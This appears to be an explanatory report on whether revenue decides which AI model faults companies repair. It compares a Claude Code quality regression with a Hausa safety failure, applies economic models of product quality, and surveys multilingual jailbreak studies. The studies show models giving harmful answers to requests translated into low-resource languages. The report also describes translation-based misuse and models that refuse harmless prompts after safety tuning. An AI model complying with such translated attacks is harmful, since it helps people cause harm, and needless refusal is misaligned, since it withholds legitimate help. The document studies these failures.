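# Which AI model failures get fixed, and how far revenue decides

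## What it means for a model failure to be fixed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are released with faults, and their makers keep finding more afterward. These range from faults that only waste the user's time to ones that can get people hurt. No company can fix them all at once, and it is an open question how far the income from different users determines which faults it fixes first. Comparing languages is a good way to test this, because a company sells the same model in many countries, and a researcher can give it the same dangerous request in English and in a language whose speakers spend almost nothing on AI.

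In March and April 2026, programmers who paid for Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that writes and edits software, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three changes the company had made. On March 4, Anthropic reduced how much the tool reasoned by default, to shorten long waits, and it reversed that change on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, and engineers fixed it on April 10. On April 16, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed on April 20. It then reset usage limits for all subscribers.

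In the other case, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked a freely downloadable OpenAI model questions in Hausa, a major West African language. One question asked what *shinkafar bera*, a highly toxic rat poison made of aluminium phosphide, does for human health. The model described it as a kind of locust and began to list what 100 grams of it contain, as in a nutrition table. The question was leading because it assumed a benefit, but 98 percent of the 61 people Inuwa-Dutse surveyed knew that this substance and a similarly misdescribed insecticide were toxic. Inuwa-Dutse blames limited safety training in Hausa, but the replies also suggest that the model had not learned what the words mean.

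These two cases alone don't prove anything about the role of money, because they involve different companies and different kinds of fault. Anthropic reversed its own recent mistakes, while the other company's model had probably never been good at Hausa. Most of the cases that follow fall somewhere between these two extremes.

### Who pays for the models

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, business contracts, payment per use and advertising. Payment per use comes mainly from software developers, who connect their own programs to a model and pay by the amount of text it processes. OpenAI began selling advertising only in 2026, after its annualized revenue had grown from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers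 to 122 Million This Year* reports that most of this revenue had come from people paying $20 a month for ChatGPT, but that the company expected a large shift towards a cheaper tier with advertisements.

By contrast, business clients account for about 80 percent of Anthropic's income, according to the estimate in EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, which also notes the company's concentration on coding. A brief news item, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), puts subscriptions at under 20 percent of 2025 revenue and sales outside the United States at about a third. A fault that drives programmers away therefore threatens Anthropic's core business.

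In early 2026 only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users had a subscription, and almost 90 percent lived outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Advertising can earn something from users who don't subscribe, but advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend. Pinterest, an image-sharing site funded by advertising, has revenue of $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents per user elsewhere, according to the same article. By August 2026 OpenAI's advertisements were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year.

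India shows how far user numbers and revenue can diverge. An OpenAI executive said in an interview that India is ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users and described turning those users into subscribers as the challenge (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). The cheaper plan there costs 399 rupees (about $5) a month, and Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that its subscribers also see advertisements. Every answer uses computing power, and the analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the advertising is partly a way to cover the cost of serving the 90 percent or more of users who do not pay.

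A low-revenue customer is a user or group of users who bring a company little income now. Companies also plan for future income. OpenAI hopes to earn roughly $110 billion from free users by 2030, which gives it some reason to keep them safe and satisfied now. None of these figures break income down by language. We can only infer that Hausa speakers bring in little from where most of them live, in Nigeria and Niger, and many of the Nigerians best able to pay can write to a chatbot in English.

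Low income and scarce text often go together, but they are separate. A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training a model, however many people speak it. Hausa is the standard example of a large one. Inuwa-Dutse puts its speakers at over 100 million, and Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, put them at over 200 million. Either figure is higher than the number of Italian speakers, yet Italian has far more text online. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, attribute this mismatch to historical differences in who had computers and the means to use them. They write that data is easily available for about 1,500 of some 7,000 living languages. The language gap is the difference between a model's results in English, or another well-supported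 language, and in a low-resource one.

### From discovery to repair

Before a company can repair a fault, somebody has to notice it. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic credits its users with the discovery, especially those who sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce. Its employees' own use of the tool and its evaluations, the tests it runs on its models, had at first missed the problems. Because users complain all the time, reports of a new fault can be hard to pick out. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an earlier episode in which the first reports looked like normal variation and stood out only as they grew more frequent and persisted. A large group of users can more easily produce that many reports, even if it pays nothing. But paying users can also cancel, which a company sees in its accounts, and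 a business with a contract usually has someone at the company to call.

Usage data is another channel. Anthropic could see, for example, that most people kept the lower reasoning setting even after it posted notices explaining how to change it. But such data is much better for showing what users do than whether an answer was true. A programmer quickly finds out when code does not run, whereas someone who believes a false statement about a poison has no reason to complain, and the people who recognise the error are those who least needed the warning.

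That leaves outsiders such as Inuwa-Dutse, who found the Hausa fault on the data-science site Kaggle, in a red-teaming contest where entrants try to make a model misbehave. Finding it there required an entrant who could write Hausa.

Next the company must decide how much the fault matters. Inuwa-Dutse scored the Hausa findings out of ten on severity of harm (8), breadth of harm (7), novelty (6) and reproducibility (8). These scores are the discoverer's own, and novelty matters more in a contest than in deciding what to repair, but the other three criteria are sensible ones for any company to use. None of the criteria measures income. Income can still affect how a company judges breadth, because the company may either count the people a fault reaches or weight them by what they pay. On Pinterest's figures, the second method would make one American user count as much as about 36 users elsewhere.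 It would give no weight to harm to third parties, such as a guest who eats what a user cooked on a chatbot's advice, because they pay the company nothing.

The choice of tool depends on the fault. Safeguards, which keep a model from causing harm, consist of its trained behaviour, its standing instructions and the filters around it. Standing instructions, the text a company places before every conversation, are the quickest to change. Anthropic repaired one fault by removing a two-sentence instruction to be brief. But adding an instruction never to recommend poison would do little for a model that mistakes the poison for an insect.

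Filters are separate models that read a user's request, and often the answer too, and label each as safe or unsafe so that the company can block unsafe ones. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes filters from refusal, in which the model itself declines a request or redirects it safely. A company can add a filter without retraining its main model, but the filter, like the main model, has to understand Hausa.

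A deeper fix is post-training, the later stage of training in which a model learns how to behave, including what to refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues show what this involves for one language. They took 10,000 English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and ran them through Google Translate. People then corrected 3,000 of the translations by fixing the grammar, replacing Western organisations and settings with local ones, and restoring harmful intent that the translation had softened. The researchers used this material to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the better answer. They followed it with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model as it was before this step. If a model lacks the vocabulary, the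 company may have to go back to an earlier stage of training and collect more ordinary Hausa text.

Revenue affects how easily a company can make a repair. If a language has many paying customers, the company probably already employs people who speak it and has tests written in it, which makes the next repair easier. Low-revenue customers may still gain from a repair made for others, since they often use the same model. Economists call this kind of effect a spillover. It can also be harmful, as when a change that suits one group makes the answers worse for another.

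Finally, somebody has to check that the repair worked. The obvious measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model helps with. This can be badly misleading in a low-resource language, because a model may give no harmful help simply because it is too weak in that language. Before any training, the model that Lemofouet and colleagues used gave no unsafe answers to their 500 harmful Hausa prompts for this reason; 96 percent of its replies were of low quality, and many did not engage with the prompt. Another AI model, Google's Gemini, judged the quality of the replies. Peppin and colleagues warn that such automatic judges are probably less reliable in low-resource languages, although Lemofouet and colleagues also read replies themselves, and their findings were consistent with Gemini's judgments.

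A repair can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. After fine-tuning on the 3,000 corrected examples alone, the same model refused 40.5 percent of harmless Hausa prompts, up from 9.6 percent. A test can detect this only if it includes harmless requests. Azime and colleagues write two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, so that the safe and unsafe prompts differ only in intent. A sound standard would count a failure as fixed when the model no longer gives the harmful answer, still helps with harmless questions on the same subject, and does both intelligibly in the language where the failure appeared.

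Few companies will meet that standard in a language they do not test. Anthropic's instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3 percent drop in performance. A company whose tests contain no Hausa will not see a fault in that language, or notice if its repair fails. Outsiders can sometimes tell which languages a company tested from the system card, the report it publishes with a model describing its tests and known faults.

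### Two versions of the claim, and four rivals

The claim that revenue decides which faults get fixed has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the income that affected users bring in is enough to predict whether a company will repair a fault, and faults that affect only low-revenue customers stay. A few clear cases of costly repairs for people who bring in almost nothing would refute this. In the weak version, among faults of similar severity and difficulty, companies tend to repair those that affect more income sooner or more thoroughly. Testing this requires comparisons because single cases cannot settle it, and some economic models predict when the tendency should appear.

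Both versions of the claim need "revenue" to mean only income from the people whom the fault affects. Bad press can reduce sales and a fine costs money, so if revenue included every effect on the company's finances, it could explain any repair and the claim would be empty. If a scandal over answers in Hausa drove away American business customers and the company then fixed the fault, the cause would be publicity, because income from Hausa speakers would have played no part.

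Difficulty is the most serious rival to revenue as an explanation of which failures get fixed. Anthropic could restore the old settings of Claude Code, while teaching a model Hausa means gathering text and finding people who can judge the results. If companies neglect low-resource languages because the work is hard, they would neglect them even if the speakers were rich. But Peppin and colleagues at Cohere, which builds multilingual models, name weak economic incentives among the reasons some languages have so little data. Money may therefore have helped create the difficulty that now seems to explain the neglect. Comparing languages that have similar amounts of text but whose speakers differ in wealth would help separate the two explanations, at least for decisions companies make now.

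Publicity is also hard to separate from revenue because they often arrive together. While Claude Code was performing badly, users cancelled subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Either the cancellations or the criticism might have prompted Anthropic to act. Better evidence comes from faults that embarrassed a company publicly but affected few paying users, and from faults that lost it customers without press coverage.

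Legal pressure can push developers to fix failures that revenue gives them little reason to fix, since a law or a court may protect people who pay nothing. If legal pressure drives repairs, they should differ by jurisdiction and their timing should match the dates when legal duties begin. A poor country with an active regulator should also do better than its spending would suggest.

Conviction, the last of the four, means that the people who run a company may repair some faults because they think they ought to. Anthropic's legal form includes something similar. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This duty leaves much to the directors' judgment and does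 not rank any language above another. The best evidence of conviction would be a repair that cost the company money, won it no attention, and was not required by law.

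## When economic theory expects a seller to repair a fault

Even an AI company that repaired faults only for profit might fix those that affect its lowest-spending customers. Whether it would depends on what it gains from the repair, and from whom. Economists have studied this since the 1970s as part of the broader question of how good a product a seller will choose to make.

### The buyer who is about to leave

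Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, considered a monopolist, a seller without competitors, that chooses the quality and price of its product and charges everyone the same price. If the seller improves the product, it can raise the price, but only by as much as the least keen buyer, whom economists call the marginal buyer, will accept before leaving. The improvement's value to all the other buyers doesn't affect the price, so the seller has no reason to consider it.

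In symbols, let x be the number of units sold and s their quality. P(x, s) is the price at which exactly x units of that quality find buyers, and C(x, s) is what they cost to make. P_s and C_s stand for how much the price and the cost rise when quality rises slightly. The seller's profit is x·P(x, s) − C(x, s), and for a given number of sales it is highest where

x·P_s(x, s) = C_s(x, s).

The left side takes the marginal buyer's valuation of a little more quality and multiplies it by the number of buyers, as though they all felt the same. A planner who wanted the greatest total benefit would instead add up the valuations of every buyer, from the keenest to the marginal one, and would stop where

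∫₀ˣ P_s(t, s) dt = C_s(x, s).

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 subscribers and a fault that would cost $3,000 to repair. The repair is worth $1 to the marginal subscriber and $5 to the average one. The company can raise its price by only $1, which brings in $1,000, so it leaves the fault alone even though its subscribers would have gained $5,000. If the repair is instead worth $5 to the marginal subscriber and $1 to the average one, the company raises the price by $5, collects $5,000 and makes a repair that is worth only $1,000 to its subscribers, provided those who value the repair at less than $5 like the product enough to stay.

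A monopolist can therefore provide too much quality as well as too little. Amir, Gama and Maret (2019) restate this result in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, but add that when the price is fixed, the seller always provides too little. An improvement then earns the seller money only from the buyers it attracts or keeps, and nothing extra from those who would have stayed anyway. Chatbots are close to this case, since free users pay nothing and the price of a $20 subscription does not rise each time the company repairs something.

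The size of the error depends on how much buyers differ. Ellison (2022) points out in the lecture slides *Monopoly* that if all buyers have the same tastes, the monopolist chooses the right quality, because the marginal buyer values quality as much as the others do. Ellison also notes an effect that often works in the opposite direction. A monopolist sells to fewer people than a planner would, and those people are the keen buyers, for whom high quality is worth providing.

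A marginal buyer is a customer close to leaving, however much revenue they bring in. A bank that pays a million dollars a year for a model is a marginal buyer if it is talking to a competitor. A student in northern Nigeria who uses a free chatbot because no other one handles her Hausa is captive, since she'll stay whatever its faults. Spence's result predicts that sellers will neglect captive customers, rich or poor. Income still matters, because a seller loses very little money when low-revenue customers leave.

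Several of the assumptions fit AI badly. The large AI companies compete with one another, so more of their customers are close to leaving. A model also has no single level of quality, because it can be good in English and poor in Hausa, and a company can improve one without the other. A more serious problem, which Amir and colleagues acknowledge, is that their analysis assumes buyers perceive quality correctly. They have organic food in mind, where shoppers can rely on a certified label for what they can't judge from the food itself. Someone who asks a chatbot about a poison has no comparable guide to the quality of the answer. The planner's calculation also covers only buyers, so neither it nor the seller's includes harm to third parties.

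### Worse versions for people who pay less

A seller may also have a reason to make a product worse on purpose. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a monopolist that sells several versions of a product but cannot tell which customers would pay most, so it has to offer everyone the same versions and prices and let them choose.

A made-up example with two buyers illustrates their argument. Each unit of quality is worth $3 to one buyer and $4 to a keener one, and a product of quality q costs q²/2 dollars to make. In a competitive market, the first buyer would get quality 3 and the keener buyer quality 4. If a monopolist offers those two versions, it can charge $9 for the cheaper one, its full value to the first buyer. It can't charge the full $16 for the better one, because the keener buyer could instead take the cheaper version and get something worth $12 for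 $9. The seller therefore has to leave that buyer a gain of $3 and charge $13.

Now the seller cuts the cheap version to quality 2 and its price to $6. It loses 50 cents of profit on that sale. But the keen buyer would now gain only $2 by switching to the cheap version, so the better version can sell for $14, a dollar more than before. The seller earns more overall by making the cheap version worse than the one its buyer was willing to pay for. If keen buyers outnumbered the others by three to one, the seller would do best to drop the cheap version and sell only to them.

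Mussa and Rosen assume that the cost of each version does not depend on the cost of the others. This suits cars better than software, which a company develops once and then copies. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) adapts the theory to products whose cost depends only on the best version, because the seller can make inferior ones at no extra cost by switching features off. A planner would then give everyone the best version. The monopolist makes that version worse than it should be, because its gain from further improvement depends on the least keen of the buyers who get it, much as in Spence's result. It also sells degraded versions to some other buyers. Under some conditions it gives everyone the same quality, for instance when buyers' needs are mostly alike. It invests more in a bigger market, because income grows while the cost of developing a given quality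 stays the same. With competition, more buyers get the full version, but sellers have less incentive to develop a good one.

This theory plausibly explains why an AI company would keep its strongest model for subscribers, but it explains language gaps much less well. Degrading a version is profitable only if it would otherwise tempt customers who would pay more, and an American programmer would not switch to Hausa to save $20 a month. So a company gains nothing by making its Hausa answers worse, and there is little reason to suspect one of trying. The theory's assumption about cost also fails here, because extending good English safeguards to Hausa costs money. Companies are much more likely to neglect a language by not spending money on it than by deliberately making its answers worse.

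### Groups that cannot cover a fixed cost

A fixed cost stays the same however many customers there are. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) gives the example of an Afghan restaurant in Fargo, North Dakota, which will open only if enough other people in Fargo want Afghan food. What a person can buy depends on how many others share that person's tastes. Waldfogel measured this with data on 246 American radio markets. Radio suited the study because a station, like software, costs the same to run for one listener as for a million, and because black and white listeners preferred very different programmes. Markets with larger black populations had more stations aimed at black listeners, and a larger share of black residents listened. A larger white population did not benefit black listeners and may have reduced their choice.

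One group of customers can harm another without meaning to. Suppose a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. A town has five people who eat only apples and five who prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple seller can serve all ten. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller opens, the five flexible customers switch, and the apple seller closes. The apple eaters now get nothing, although there are as many of them as before.

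Nigerians who speak Hausa but can also write to a chatbot in English are in a similar position to the flexible customers. When they use English, income that might have paid for work on Hausa counts as income from English, so the seller has less reason to improve Hausa for people who speak only that language.

Newspapers are closer to AI in one respect, because most American cities have a single main paper, which cannot suit everyone. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, reports that black residents were less likely to subscribe in cities with larger white populations, where the paper leaned towards white readers' tastes. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* explains more generally that when fixed costs are high, groups with different preferences can hurt each other through the market. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*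 (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2016) measures the effect in radio by calculating how much weight a planner would have to give each group's welfare to choose the stations the market produced. The weight on white listeners was two to three times the weight on black listeners.

Fixed costs are probably the best economic explanation for neglected languages, though here too the fit is imperfect. A radio signal reaches one city, whereas a company sells its model worldwide, so Hausa speakers in every country count towards the same total. Marginal Revolution's *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), a blog review of Waldfogel's book on these ideas, similarly argues that the book is too pessimistic and should have started with satellite radio, which serves scattered listeners together. Waldfogel does accept in the book that larger markets and cheaper customisation help. But Hausa already has many speakers,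 and a hundred million people who each bring in almost nothing may not bring in enough to cover a fixed cost, just as the patients with a rare disease can be too few to pay for a drug.

The other difference is that an AI company doesn't build a separate product for each language. Training it pays for in English may also improve the model's behaviour in Hausa. This kind of benefit from one group to another hardly existed in radio.

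### A rule for repairs

These theories suggest what a profit-seeking company would compare before it repaired anything. It makes the repair if

R + L + S > C.

R is retained income, which is the income from affected users multiplied by the share of it that the company would lose if the fault stayed. L is the legal and reputational loss that the repair prevents when those users are the people harmed, multiplied by the chance of that loss. S is the spillover, which is everything the repair gains or saves the company through other people, and it can be negative. C is the cost of the repair, including any business lost to over-refusal. Each dollar counts in only one term, and only R is income from the affected users.

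Here is an example with invented numbers. A language has 600,000 users who each bring in $2 a year, or $1.2 million. A fault in the model's safeguards harms 600 of them each year, and each harm amounts to $1,000 in medical bills, lost wages and suffering. A repair would cost $300,000 and prevent $600,000 of harm in its first year, so it is worth doing. But only 1 percent of users would leave over the fault, so the repair would preserve just $12,000 a year in income. If L and S are zero, the company would need 25 years to recover the cost, so it leaves the fault in place. For retained income alone to cover the repair within a year, a quarter of the users would have to be ready to leave over this fault, or each user would have to bring in $50 instead of $2.

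The repair saves the average user a dollar a year in expected harm. If the company could charge every user that extra dollar, it would collect $600,000 and make the repair. It can't charge more if users don't know about the fault or if they use the service for free.

Now suppose that anyone can exploit the fault. Someone in Chicago uses a program to translate a request for dangerous instructions into the neglected language, sends it to the model, and translates the answer back. The company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that this will end in a $5 million loss. That adds $500,000 to S and brings the left side of the rule to $512,000, so the company makes the repair. Any chance above about 6 percent would have been enough. The speakers of the language get the repair because of this risk, even though they bring in no more money and suffer no more harm than before.

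By comparison, suppose the company earns $6 billion a year in English, and repairing a minor annoyance there keeps just 0.1 percent of that income. This is still $6 million, or 500 times what the repair in the small language would keep. If the English repair also costs $300,000, it returns $20 for every dollar spent, against $1.71 for the repair that the man in Chicago made worthwhile. Both repairs pass the test, but a company that is short of engineers will do the English one first, so a difference in income can delay a repair even when it doesn't prevent it.

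The rule can account for a company's conviction by adding a term on the left, the value of the harm prevented multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1. The weight is how much the company cares about harm that will never cost it anything. In the example, a company with w above 0.48 would repair the fault without any outside threat. That is a fairly demanding standard, since the company would have to be willing to spend about 48 cents of its own money to spare a stranger a dollar's worth of harm.

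In practice the decision is less exact than the rule suggests, because no company knows these numbers precisely. Outside pressure can also lead to a poor repair. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer will choose the measures that reduce risk most efficiently only if the developer, or whoever is pressing it, has sound beliefs about the risk. When the pressure comes from regulators, the public or badly informed staff, the company works to satisfy them. In the example, it could avoid most of the $500,000 loss by blocking every question in the neglected language that mentions a chemical. This would stop the misuse from Chicago, but it would also block a farmer who asks how to store rat poison safely.

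### Which faults should persist

If a language brings in little money, R is close to zero for every fault in it, so repair depends on the other terms. Where the law is also weak and the press isn't paying attention, S is the only term left. The rule then predicts that companies will repair faults in any language if outsiders can exploit them, but will leave unrepaired those that hurt only low-revenue customers.

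Instructions for making a weapon are the clearest example of an exploitable fault, since whoever reads them can be anywhere. The OpenAI model's description of a rat poison as a kind of locust is at the other extreme, because no foreign attacker has any use for it. The people it could harm are Hausa speakers and those they feed or look after.

Researchers can test this prediction within one language. If a company fixes one fault in Hausa but not another, the scarcity of Hausa text cannot be the whole reason, because it applies to both. It could still be part of the reason if it makes one harder to fix than the other. For example, a company may be able to catch a request for a weapon by translating it into English and running its English filter, whereas correcting a model's errors about a local product takes people who know the product. Difficulty would then produce the same pattern as revenue.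 The most informative cases are those where the two explanations predict different outcomes, such as a local fault that is easy to fix but remains, or an exploitable fault that is hard to fix but gets fixed anyway.

A fault adds little danger beyond its own language if the model's Hausa is too poor for its instructions to be useful, or if an attacker can get the same answer more easily in English. The company then has little reason to repair it. Pressure to repair should therefore grow as models become more fluent in a language. It would count against this prediction if companies let their models answer dangerous requests for years in languages the models handled well. Repeated repairs to purely local faults that no outsider had complained about would also count against it, because they would suggest that companies' convictions matter more than the rule implies.

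### Whether markets reward safety

The size of R depends on whether customers leave an unsafe product, and people who work on AI safety disagree about this. Some think unsafe products do not sell. Aschenbrenner made an early and forceful case for this view in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches people at most intellectual work, and aligning an AI system means getting it to do what its makers intend. Aschenbrenner argued that society cares a great deal about safety, that a company's ability to align its AGI could well decide whether it can deploy it, and that a solution might therefore be worth a lot of money. Customers also have more ordinary reasons to prefer safer models. No firm wants a model that leaks its accounts, and much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more predictable and better at following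 instructions, which customers will pay for.

Sceptics reply that buyers can reward only what they see. A competitor can win a customer by demonstrating that its model writes code the other model can't. But when a model gives dangerous advice once in many thousands of conversations, a competitor can't demonstrate that its own is safer, because the two will look the same in any short trial. In the worked example, one user in a thousand comes to harm each year. Somebody who knows a hundred other users has about a one in ten chance of hearing of a case that year, even if everyone harmed realises the model was to blame. Under these conditions a company profits from making its model appear safe, and it may profit less from finding out whether the model is safe.

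Sellers might overcome this problem by disclosing quality or by signaling it through price. In the model in *Communicating Quality* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2008), a firm with a better product typically has to distort its price to show buyers that it is better. The firm with the worst product will not disclose its quality if disclosure costs anything, since it already earns as much as it would if buyers knew everything. A company that offers a chatbot for free can't use price as a signal, so users depend on disclosure or on somebody else's tests.

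The optimists' best answer is that buyers do not have to spot rare faults themselves. A large customer can hire people to test a model before signing a contract. Reputation also helps, because a company that expects a good margin on years of future sales risks losing all of it if it is caught selling something dangerous. Every public incident makes buyers more careful, which should increase the reward for safety.

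Sceptics reasonably answer that a scandal at one company can put customers off chatbots in general, so a careful company can lose customers over its competitors' mistakes and gets only part of the benefit of its own care. On that reasoning, companies would share safety research quite freely and still spend too little on it. Testing and the incentive to protect a reputation also depend on revenue. A bank's testers try the languages in which the bank does business, and a company has little future profit to lose by failing a user who brings in $2 a year.

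Much of the disagreement is about how many dangerous faults paying customers notice before the faults do serious damage. The optimists have a strong case for faults like those in Claude Code, which subscribers noticed at work. But for low-revenue languages, the answer matters less than either side might expect. In the worked example, even if all 600 people harmed recognise the cause, stop using the product and each persuade nine friends to stop, the company loses 6,000 users, or 1 percent of the total, and $12,000 a year. It still has no commercial reason to spend $300,000 on the repair.

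## Tests of harmful requests in many languages

The rule for repairs predicts that companies will fix weak safeguards even in a low-revenue language, because people who don't speak the language can exploit them with a translation program. Since 2023, researchers have tested for such weaknesses by giving models the same harmful requests in several languages and comparing how often the responses are unsafe.

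### The first tests

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests with Google Translate and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Slator's *Large Language Model Translation Safety* reports that they tested 12 languages, grouped as low-, mid- and high-resource. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that GPT-4 helped with under 1 percent of the requests in English and 79 percent in the low-resource languages. The 79 percent counts every request that got a harmful answer in at least one of those languages, so the rate in any single language was lower. In high-resource languages the rate stayed below 15 percent, according to Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues' (2026) review of 50 studies, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*.

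Models were known to be much weaker in these languages, but GPT-4's answers were still good enough to be harmful. Yong and colleagues pointed out that inequality between languages had mainly hurt speakers of the neglected ones, but could now also help wrongdoers who spoke English, because anyone could use translation tools.

In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues released *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, which introduced MultiJail, a test of 315 requests covering 18 kinds of harm, with each request in ten languages. As *PowerBench* (2026) explains, Deng and colleagues studied both deliberate misuse and accidental exposure. In deliberate misuse, somebody combines a translated request with a jailbreak, a text meant to get around the model's safeguards. In accidental exposure, people ask in their own language and get a harmful answer. Even without a jailbreak,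 requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content. Under the rule for repairs, deliberate misuse is an exploitable fault and accidental exposure is mostly a local one.

By 2024 the leading models were doing better, at least in some languages. *Multilingual Blending* (2024) put 120 malicious questions to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4o answered none in English and seven (5.83 percent) each in Greek and Filipino. The older GPT-3.5 answered 15.84 percent in Irish. These questions and languages differ from those of 2023, so the drop from 79 percent does not measure how much OpenAI's models improved.

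### MultiJail on newer models

Running the old test again on new models gives a better measure of change. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) did this for *ROK-FORTRESS*, a larger study by Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model tests, and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. They collected 81,900 responses from 13 models, which works out to two per model for each request in each language. The unsafe response rate was 24.5 percent in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2 percent in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The table gives the difference for each model, with positive numbers where the low-resource languages were less safe.

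| Model | Developer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | Meta | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | LG | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Google | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | −0.5 |
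| Llama 4 | Meta | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | −1.5 |

The first three models account for the whole average gap, and the gap across the other ten averages about zero. Two of the three are small models from 2024, although Lee and colleagues describe all 13 as released in 2025 and 2026. The third is Mistral Large 3, a large, recent model from a French company.

Some of the details may be unreliable. Lee and colleagues write that all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have gaps within one point, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. They also give a p-value of 0.24 for the overall gap of 2.3 points, so a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in four if the two groups of languages were equally safe. Chance would almost never produce that gap with tens of thousands of independent responses on each side, but they may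 have grouped the responses to each request, which would be reasonable. It is harder to see why they mark Mistral's gap as statistically significant but not the two larger ones. None of this changes the main finding that most of these models were about as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in the high-resource languages.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on a much larger scale, collecting 1.9 million responses from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, which makes Grok. They tested most models at four settings for how random the answers are, giving 61 configurations in all, and put each request to each configuration ten times. In 22 configurations, the model was less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and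 two of the five Claude configurations, so they represent far fewer than 22 separate models. OpenAI's GPT models still tended to do worst in Swahili or Javanese, though their unsafe response rates across all ten languages were only 4.2 to 6.6 percent.

Grok's unsafe response rate was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only seemed safer in Bengali because it understood less and gave useless answers that were counted as safe. Only 2.2 percent of Grok's responses showed a failure to understand. After they corrected for these, Grok was still 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in each low-resource language. They found a similar reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a separate set of requests that covers six other languages.

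### Languages outside MultiJail

MultiJail's three low-resource languages each have tens of millions of speakers. Results can be very different for languages with less written material. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 61.5 percent in Yoruba, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. MultiJail includes only English among these languages.

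A year earlier, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) had found a similar jump in tests of three small open models on 572 requests in 14 languages. A smaller version of Qwen2.5 complied with about 74 percent of the requests in Yoruba and between 8.7 and 23.4 percent in each of the other 13 languages. Llama 3.1-8B, which had the widest gap in the MultiJail rerun, complied with 82.9 percent of the Yoruba requests.

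These are older models, but some newer ones have the same weakness. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages and a tool for looking up information. When Google's Gemma-4-31B answered without using the tool, 1.7 to 24.5 percent of its responses were harmful, depending on the language. The rate was highest in Igbo, which is spoken in Nigeria. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful answers without the tool in any of the seven languages, which also included Lao and Haitian Creole, but it did give some after calling the tool.

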